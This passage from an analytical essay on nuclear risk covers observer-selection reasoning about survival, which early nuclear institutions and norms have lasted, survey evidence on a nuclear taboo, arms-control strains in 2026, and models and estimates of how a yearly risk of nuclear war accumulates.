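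### How observers should count themselves

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from two rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among. Under the self-indication assumption, they treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

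Different rules for selecting observers can give different answers. *How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) describes a prison with one block of two cells and another of six. Each block has a cell 2, and a prisoner learns that he is in a cell with that number. If he was equally likely to be any of the eight prisoners, the chance that he is in the small block is 50 per cent. If someone first picked a block at random and then picked him at random from it, the chance is 75 per cent. Garisto argues that anyone who claims a selection effect has to state which kind of selection they mean.

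Trammell tested both rules on a simple history that can last for one or two periods, with one observer in each. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is dangerous, with a 50 per cent risk of extinction after the first period, or entirely safe. An observer should then give these probabilities that it is dangerous:

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| In the first period | 60% | 50% |
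| In the second period, after surviving | 33% | 33% |

Self-sampling gives a higher initial estimate of the danger because a larger share of the observers in dangerous worlds live in the first period. This is a small version of the doomsday argument, according to which people who find themselves early in history should expect fewer people to come after them. Observers under both rules lower their estimates once they have survived, and they arrive at the same estimate.

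Self-sampling and self-indication do not always give exactly the same answer. When Trammell allowed for a third period and compared a 50 per cent risk with a 10 per cent one, an observer in the second period gave the higher risk a probability of 40 per cent under self-sampling and 36 per cent under self-indication. Lukas Finnveden found a similar difference, 38.5 against 35.7 per cent, with two periods and a second inhabited planet. Both calculations started with equal confidence in the two risks, so survival still counted as evidence of safety under either rule.

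The shadow applies in full only with an unusual reference class. Suppose the universe contains many inhabited planets, and people count themselves only among observers who have reached the same stage of history. Every member of that class has survived, whether the danger was large or small, so surviving teaches a member nothing about the danger. Crisford reached a similar conclusion in his post, but he thought such a class strange and hard to define. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for one.

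Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, prefers not to base such reasoning on a choice of reference class. He holds that people who know who and when they are should normally match their confidence to the known chances. Someone about to toss a fair coin should expect heads with 50 per cent confidence, even if the result will affect how many people are born later. He expects this to be controversial because it conflicts with some ways of applying the self-sampling assumption. But a critic who prefers standard self-sampling still has to treat survival as evidence.

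### Whether near misses escape the bias

Survivorship can also bias a count of near misses, because survivors can't count the crises that killed everyone. Suppose a crisis like the one over Cuba had an even chance of happening in a given decade, and a 1 in 3 chance of ending in human extinction. Q would be 2/3, and survivors would find such crises in 40 per cent of decades, not 50. If the crisis instead had a 1 in 3 chance of leading to nuclear war, and the war a 1 in 50 chance of killing everyone, survivors would find such crises in 49.8 per cent of decades. For any plausible estimate of how deadly a war would be, the missing crises are too few to matter. Thomas's argument implies that the count needs no correction in either case.

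A count of crises doesn't show how likely each one was to end in catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues show that, in a world with four chances for disaster, survivors who find no disasters in their past learn nothing about how deadly disasters are. Those who find several can infer that disasters are probably not extremely deadly, since few people live through a series of events that usually kill everyone.

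If each of the 13 near misses in the Chatham House study had carried a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving them all. The length of the list is therefore evidence against a risk that high in each case.

Smaller nuclear disasters are better evidence because they would leave survivors who knew about them. If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro, or a submarine had destroyed an American warship with a nuclear torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, almost everyone would have lived to hear about it. No such event has happened since 1945. That counts against a high risk of nuclear use of any kind, unless every use would have escalated until it killed everyone. Secrecy can hide false alarms and damaged weapons, but opening archives lets historians correct for that.

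### Which warnings selection can protect

The difficulty of judging a danger one has survived does not help defend C. P. Snow's forecast. If a bomb had gone off by accident in the 1960s, billions of people would have been alive to confirm that he was right. Russell's forecast for the end of the century included a return to barbarism, which would also have left witnesses. Most advocates of "one world or none" predicted ruined cities and the end of civilisation, which some people would have survived. For all these forecasts, the years without a nuclear disaster count as ordinary evidence.

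A selection effect could protect only the claim that human extinction was likely from the evidence of our survival, and even that requires a reference class that hardly anyone defends. It would also create a problem for people who share Ord's view of the period. Ord argues that humanity's long history shows natural risks are low, but it could not show this if survival were no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tried to correct for this problem in 2019. Thomas argues that they had no need to. On his analysis, humanity's long history supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times as strongly as one of 1 in 14,000.

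Survival is very weak evidence against a risk as small as 1 in 250, so more moderate versions of the warning do not need to be defended against it. Someone who had put the risk at 1 in 2 should now be much less confident of that figure, and the fact that only survivors can look back on the danger does not restore that confidence.

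## Which early nuclear institutions and norms have lasted

A generation can be decisive because of the lasting institutions and norms it creates, as well as the dangers it survives. Lock-in is a state of affairs that lasts a very long time and is very hard to reverse once established. Russell hoped for a good kind of lock-in when he predicted in 1945 that an international atomic authority would perpetuate itself. Governments never created that authority, but over the next 25 years they set up several lesser arrangements that still exist.

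An arrangement's founders were decisive only if it meets three conditions. It must have lasted. It must have been contingent, meaning that it could easily have been otherwise, because people who did what anyone in their place would have done decided very little. And it must be hard for later people to end, even if they want to, because an arrangement that survives only because nobody objects could disappear as soon as somebody does.

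| Arrangement | In force since | Alternative at the time | What it takes to undo or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | 1945 | A narrower veto | Ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five veto holders |
| US president's sole authority over nuclear use | 1945 in practice, 1948 as written policy | Military control | An act of Congress or a president's own order |
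| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | An agency that held nuclear fuel | Members can leave by written notice |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | A ban on all tests, or no ban | Members can leave on three months' notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | No treaty, or one that expired | Members can leave on three months' notice |

### The veto and the president's authority

The veto is the hardest of the five to remove, but it did not result from the bomb. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945, and fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test. Smaller countries attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them and told them they would be doing the same if they rejected the veto.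 He was probably right that the great powers would not join without one. The veto therefore rates poorly on contingency. Its details were open, since the Soviet Union at first wanted to be able to block even discussion of a dispute, but some kind of veto was close to unavoidable.

The Security Council veto has lasted through changes in who holds it. The Communist government took over China's seat from the Nationalists in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States committed to reforming the United Nations. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention the veto, and none of the three countries could lose it without agreeing to the change.

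The president's authority over the bomb began as a restraint on its use. The order of 25 July 1945 that led to the bombing of Hiroshima let commanders drop further bombs as soon as the weapons were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman stopped this and required his express permission for any more. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In September 1948, a National Security Council policy paper confirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president.

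Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This rule was meant to keep generals from using the bomb, but it now allows one person to start a nuclear war. The president proves his identity with a code, and officers pass the order to missile and submarine crews within minutes. Nobody else, including the secretary of defence, has to agree. However, Eisenhower secretly allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Kennedy left those instructions in place, though in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe.

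The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike was a contingent choice, since military control was a real alternative, but it could easily be reversed. A president could sign an order requiring a second official's consent, though a successor could cancel it. Since 2016, members of Congress have proposed bills to forbid a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war, but none has passed. Defenders of sole authority point out that a missile can arrive in half an hour, which leaves no time for a group to decide. That is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but not a first strike.

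### The agency and the test ban

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never became an important store of fuel. It is best known for its inspections, which it carries out under agreements called safeguards. Inspectors check records, install seals and cameras, and take samples to confirm that governments have not moved material from civilian plants into weapons.

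This is close to the system that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report predicted would fail, in which governments run the plants and inspectors check on them. The prediction was partly right. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned how far the work had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency has lasted partly by making changes such as the stronger type of agreement its board approved in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places. It still cannot punish anyone, but it can report a government to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

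The Partial Test Ban Treaty could easily have banned all nuclear tests. But in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The Americans wanted seven visits and Khrushchev offered three, so the treaty left out underground tests. France and China refused to join but gave up atmospheric tests anyway, France after 1974 and China after 1980, and no country has held one since. This record is little evidence that the ban could resist reversal, however, because underground tests gave weapons designers most of what they wanted.

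In 1996, governments tried to extend the partial test ban of 1963 to all nuclear tests with the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. This restraint has so far depended on habit and on each government's expectation that if it tested, others would too.

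### Kennedy's forecast and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told a news conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. At the time four did: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By the end of the 1970s China had joined them, India had exploded a device and Israel, as nearly all experts believe, had secretly built some weapons. That made seven countries, about half of Kennedy's lowest figure. Pakistan and North Korea followed later, which makes nine today, as listed in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

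Kennedy's warning was conditional, since he introduced it with the words "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a test ban, but the 1963 treaty can explain little of the difference between his warning and what happened. It allowed underground tests, and a country can build a simple bomb without testing the design first, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better candidate for an early institution that has lasted. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a bomb before 1967, and requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties.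 India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia seriously considered building a bomb before they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Countries that have already lost interest in the bomb are the most likely to sign, so these cases do not show that the treaty changed anyone's mind. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. American alliances also mattered. West Germany could do without a bomb partly because the United States promised to defend it, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

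The Non-Proliferation Treaty depended heavily on political choices that could have gone differently. In the early 1960s the American government wanted to create a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would share in. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that permitted this, and agreement became possible only after President Lyndon Johnson let the plan drop. When the treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, members could have extended it for a fixed period and made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. They extended it indefinitely instead, and countries without the bomb gave up their best means of putting pressure on those that had it. Amending the treaty requires the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, so members would find it very hard to change its division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear.

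### Evidence that leaders observed a taboo

The nuclear taboo is a shared norm that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, whatever advantage it might bring. A leader who holds back because the enemy might retaliate, or because ordinary bombs would work as well, is being prudent and may not be following a taboo. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald therefore studied wars in which the United States had little to fear from enemy nuclear weapons. She compared decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, and searched the records for reasons that were not purely military.

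She finds no taboo in 1945 and the beginnings of one in the 1950s. Her strongest evidence comes from officials who resented it. In February 1953 Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart as a "special category". The minutes of a meeting that March record that he and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" on using these weapons would have to be destroyed, which implies they thought it had some force.

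In 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a small group to study whether nuclear weapons could help defend Khe Sanh, a besieged American base in Vietnam. Officials in Washington told him to stop because they feared the public would find out. In 1991, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff examine nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. They found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of weapons, and the idea went no further.

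Officials in 1968 may have had no moral objection themselves, but they expected other people to have one. Tannenwald counts this as an effect of the taboo. Powell's study is weaker evidence for her view, since it gave a military reason for restraint. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call the pattern a "tradition of non-use", which he thinks rests largely on governments' concern for their reputations. The difference affects how long restraint is likely to last. A government that avoids the bomb for practical reasons may use it once those reasons change, whereas a true taboo should hold even when the bomb is plainly the best weapon available. Few such cases have occurred, so researchers have asked the public about hypothetical ones.

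### What the survey experiments found

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote laboratory in Syria. Respondents read that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and that either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only the chance of success. When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance of working, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to nearly 40 per cent when the conventional attack's chance fell to 70 per cent, and to about half when it fell to 45 per cent.

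If most people observed a taboo against using nuclear weapons, the odds of success should have made little difference to their choices. Four fifths did avoid the bomb when it offered no advantage, which shows that they disliked it, but many changed their minds when it offered a better chance of success. Those who still opposed using it mostly worried that other countries might follow the precedent against the United States or its allies, so their objection also rested on a calculation of advantage.

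Sagan and Valentino raised the moral stakes considerably in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States goes to war. The president can either continue a ground invasion that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to try to shock Iran into surrender. Different groups of Americans read versions that described different attacks.

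| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

The 11-point gap between the two attacks that kill 100,000 people measures how much respondents minded the bomb itself. Killing twenty times as many people with it reduced support by only 8 points. About 59 per cent said they would approve of the president's decision to use the bomb at either death toll, so some people who preferred the invasion would have supported him anyway. This is a problem for the idea that fear of public outrage restrains presidents, although they may have feared a reaction that would not come, at least at home.

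But the scenario in the Iran study removes most of the reasons for doubt that a real crisis would supply. It gives respondents precise death tolls, and they don't have to live with the consequences of their choice. When one version offered a settlement that left Iran's leader in a purely religious role, about two fifths chose it. Later researchers also found that opinion depends on what people are thinking about. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that prompting people to think about the laws of war lowered their support for bombing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear attack does to people had a similar effect.

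Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments similar to the American ones in Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that many people in each country were also willing to use nuclear weapons when they offered a military advantage. Russians were more reluctant. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found strong opposition to using nuclear weapons in a war with NATO.

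None of these studies tests the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied records of crisis games that American officials and military officers played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. A taboo among leaders could survive without much public support, but its survival would then depend on who became president.

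### Under strain in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two countries without a formal arms control treaty for the first time since the 1970s (Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*). The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Moscow offered to keep the warhead limits for a year if Washington did the same, but Washington did not take up the offer. American officials want any new treaty to include China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

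The founders of the nuclear age set no lasting limit on the size of arsenals. Governments first negotiated limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Such limits were usually for fixed periods, and the last of them has now lapsed. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the Shenzhen summit produced a promise of talks on nuclear risks but no agreement on arsenal size.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no expiry date, but its members meet about every five years to review it. On 22 May 2026 the review conference in New York ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American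 delegation insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian plants under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that all three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Changes to the draft give some support to the second explanation. An early version stated, as countries without nuclear weapons wanted, that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final version omitted this sentence and a call for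 a successor to New START, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The failure leaves every member's legal duties in force, but the danger is that governments will stop believing that the others intend to fulfill theirs. In his closing remarks, the American delegate suggested that the review conferences might no longer be relevant. The next one is due in 2031.

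The halt in testing may be more fragile. In 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear tests for the first time since 1992, accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Russia has said that it will test if the United States does. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors for tests, warned of a "domino effect" if countries resumed testing, in Kommersant's interview *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. No country is known to have exploded a nuclear device since North Korea did in 2017. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, meant to help detect nuclear tests that a country muffles by setting them off inside a large underground space.

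The taboo has lasted through the war in Ukraine, where Russia has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons but has not used one. In 2024 Russia widened the conditions for nuclear use in its official doctrine. The three presidents at Shenzhen repeated the statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A leader could agree with this and still consider using one small nuclear weapon on a battlefield, if he thought the war would not escalate further.

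### Lock-in or long persistence

Eighty-one years is a long time for a political arrangement to last but very short compared with the centuries that Parfit and Ord have in mind. An arrangement with a constant 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 44 per cent chance of lasting 81 years and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. If the yearly chance is 0.07 per cent, the figures are 94 per cent and about 50 per cent. The second arrangement is only about twice as likely as the first to last 81 years, even though it has even odds of lasting a millennium and the first is almost certain to fail long before then. Survival so far therefore cannot show lock-in, and the case for lock-in has to rest on how hard the arrangement is to reverse.

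The Security Council veto comes closest to that standard, but even a rule that can be used to block its own repeal can end. In the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, a single member could use the *liberum veto* to block all business, including any attempt to abolish it. It paralysed the parliament repeatedly from 1652. Reformers got round it by holding special sessions that decided by majority, and the constitution of 1791 abolished it after 139 years. The Security Council veto has existed for little more than half as long, and a war or the collapse of the United Nations could end it without any amendment to the UN Charter.

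The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the strongest candidate for lock-in among the arrangements that the bomb itself produced. It might never have been agreed, it probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers well below the range Kennedy warned of, and its members cannot easily rewrite it. But any member can withdraw with three months' notice, and several withdrawals at once could destroy the treaty. States cannot formally withdraw from the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but a single use that brought a clear advantage might weaken it more than decades of restraint had strengthened it. Both the treaty and the taboo are better described as long-lasting than as locked in.

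The most durable legacy of the period is the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, which the Pugwash scientists said in 1958 could never be destroyed. It is harder to undo than any treaty. But it depended little on any one country's choices, because physicists in several countries understood the basic facts by 1940, and someone would almost certainly have built a bomb within a few decades even if the United States had not.

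## Nuclear war as a continuing risk

A nuclear war can start in any year that a government keeps nuclear weapons ready to fire. According to the continuing-risk reading, people got through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, but the danger continued for their children and grandchildren.

### Which kind of risk the bomb brought

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, or step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids pose a state risk, because the longer people go without a way to deflect them, the more likely a disastrous impact becomes. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another. It depends on how people make the change and ends once they have made it.

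Nuclear weapons brought both temporary and continuing dangers. Between 1945 and the early 1960s, the world went from having no nuclear weapons to having two large forces that could each survive a surprise attack. Some dangers were specific to that transition. The American monopoly led Russell to recommend an ultimatum, and bombers crowded onto a few airfields later gave each side a reason to strike first. Neither government had experience handling a nuclear crisis. Most of these dangers had shrunk by the mid-1960s, but a false warning or a confrontation that gets out of control can still start a war.

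Supporters of world government were in effect proposing to accept a transition risk to escape a state risk. Suppose that setting up a world authority had carried a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war but would have removed the danger afterwards. If the yearly risk without one was 1 per cent, the cumulative risk would have passed 10 per cent after about eleven years. If it was 0.1 per cent, that would have taken about 105 years. Abolishing the weapons would not remove the danger completely, since governments could rebuild them.

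Hellman, the engineer who broke the path to war into four steps, contrasts the views of two former American defence secretaries. James Schlesinger thought the country would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara warned that relying on it indefinitely "will destroy nations". They could both be right, because if deterrence has a fixed chance of failing each year and nothing ever replaces it, it will almost certainly fail eventually.

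### How a yearly risk builds up

With a constant annual hazard rate h, the chance of at least one nuclear war within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. The same formula applies to Russell's small monthly risks.

| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 100 years | Chance within 300 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10,000 years |

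If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant 1 per cent, the chance of one over the next century is 63 per cent, the same as it was in 1945. Under that assumption, 81 years of peace have made war neither overdue nor less likely. They can only change people's estimate of the yearly risk.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war started at 1 per cent and halved every 25 years, the chance of one ever happening would be about 31 per cent. Humanity could therefore have good odds of avoiding nuclear war for ever if it kept reducing the yearly risk, even if the risk never reached zero.

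### What one generation can add

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, applied similar reasoning to existential catastrophe, using a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had developed. Let r be the chance of an existential catastrophe in each century, and count every century that humanity survives as worth 1. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

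S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Each term is 1 − r times the one before it, so S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)S. Solving for S gives

S = (1 − r) / r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries.

Now suppose that the people of one century remove all the risk in their own time but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. Humanity is then sure to survive that century and can expect four more, or five in total. The gain is one century, whatever the value of r. A higher risk does not make their efforts more important in this model, though people who think the danger is very high may expect it to. If a high risk never falls, whatever they save will probably be lost soon afterwards.

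The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for a limited period that includes the present century, and 0.1 per cent a century after that.

| How long the dangerous period lasts | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 28 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 1 century |
| For ever | 1 century |

The decisive-generation claim therefore depends on both how great the danger is and what happens after it. A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's argument says that preventing a catastrophe would be overwhelmingly important only if high risk lasted fewer than 50 centuries and then fell below 1 per cent a century. The table shows that 50 is a generous limit. Thorstad doubts that such a fall is coming. But even a one in ten chance that the dangerous period lasts only a century would make this century's safety worth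 about 20 centuries, so relying on the smaller figure requires great confidence that the danger is permanent.

A generation can also do more good by reducing risk permanently than by reducing it temporarily. Permanently halving a risk of 20 per cent a century would raise the value of the future from four centuries' worth to nine, a gain five times as large as that from removing all the risk for a single century. On this arithmetic, a treaty that slightly but permanently lowered the risk could matter more than surviving the Cuban missile crisis.

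The yearly risk of nuclear war can't be put straight into Thorstad's formula, because humanity would probably recover from a war. If war had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, and each war had a 1 in 50 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, r would be about 2 per cent a century and the future would be worth about 50 centuries. The model also treats every century as equally valuable, whereas a future that kept improving would be worth more. And the model is no argument against preventing a war for the sake of the people it would kill. Einstein and Russell also had that reason, which doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts.

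### Estimates of the yearly risk

The estimates differ partly because they are about different events. The table converts each to a yearly rate and shows the resulting risk over a century if that rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like the one over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | American–Russian war caused by a mistaken warning | 0.9% (range 0.02% to 7%) | 60% at the median |
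| Experts, 2024 survey | War that kills at least 10 million people | 0.24% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 survey | War that kills at least 10 million people | 0.05% | 5% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2022 tournament | War that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | War that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.05% | 5% |

Hellman's three possible triggers in about fifty years amount to 6 per cent a year. Multiplying this by the one in three that became a crisis, and by his 1 to 25 per cent chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale war, gives

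0.06 × 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.02% and 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.5%

Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. He makes a much simpler argument in *Acceptable nuclear risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, where he reports asking people how long deterrence could last if nothing changed. Almost everyone thought 10 years was too short and 1,000 too long, which left 100 years as the nearest power of ten and implied a risk of about 1 per cent a year. This estimate rests on people's intuitions, which may all be wrong in the same way.

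Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and a colleague used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. The analyst multiplies the chances of failure where several safeguards must all fail, and roughly adds them where any one of several causes is enough. The model combines the yearly number of alarms with the chance that officers and leaders mistake one for a real attack at every stage. Nobody knows the chances of error at the later stages well, because no alarm has ever got that far. The top of the model's range, 7 per cent a year, is 350 times the bottom, and three steps that are each uncertain by a factor of seven would produce a spread about that wide. The top figure can hardly be right as a constant rate, since it would have left less than a 1 per cent chance of going 65 years without a nuclear war.

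Baum and colleagues gave no probability in their later, more general model because they thought estimating one would take more detailed analysis than a single paper could provide.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) interviewed and surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Respondents could consider every route to war, including those a model leaves out, but no one can check how they weighed them. It's also unclear how well the superforecasters' skill at short-term questions carries over to events that have never happened.

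In the institute's earlier tournament, the two groups also disagreed even when they answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports the answers of 169 forecasters to questions about nuclear wars of different sizes. The specialists again gave higher estimates. They may know of dangers that others miss, or people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become specialists. *Forecasting nuclear escalation risks* (2025), a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses the amount of disagreement between forecasters and experts to gauge how uncertain the forecasts are.

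Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Hellman used the record of the Cold War, while the surveys were about the coming decades. The American government's public estimates of the risk of nuclear war fell from 10 per cent a year at the start of the Cold War to between 0.5 and 2 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s and 0.1 per cent in the 1980s. These figures are guesses too, and the one for the 1980s is surprisingly low, given that Petrov's false alarm happened in that decade.

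All the central estimates in the table are consistent with 81 years without a nuclear war, but they imply that one within a few centuries is anywhere from fairly unlikely to nearly certain. The evidence that the danger continues is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

### Weapons and crises in 2026

The world's stockpile of usable nuclear warheads is no longer shrinking. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.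 SIPRI expects the total number of warheads to start rising soon as well, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while several countries deploy new ones.

China, which has about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in northern China, and it could have as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, its stockpile would be only a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'. The growth may affect the likelihood of war more than its destructiveness. Two rival countries can negotiate matching limits, but if the United States seeks enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, it may alarm each of them.

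Nuclear-armed countries have also fought each other recently. In May 2025, after a militant attack in India, India and Pakistan exchanged drone and missile strikes for 88 hours, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, although SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Such strikes are dangerous even if the attacker has no nuclear aims, because the defender may fear losing its nuclear weapons and feel pressured to use them first. Like the two countries' 1999 clash in Kashmir, the fighting did not lead to nuclear war, but it escalated further than that clash had.

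The sharpest dispute of late 2026 concerns Kaliningrad, a Russian territory of about a million people between Poland and Lithuania. It has no land link to the rest of Russia, and The Week's *Kaliningrad* says it gets much of its energy and supplies through Lithuania under a transit agreement. It somewhat resembles West Berlin during the Cold War with the sides reversed, since one bloc has to defend an exposed territory that the other could cut off without firing a shot.

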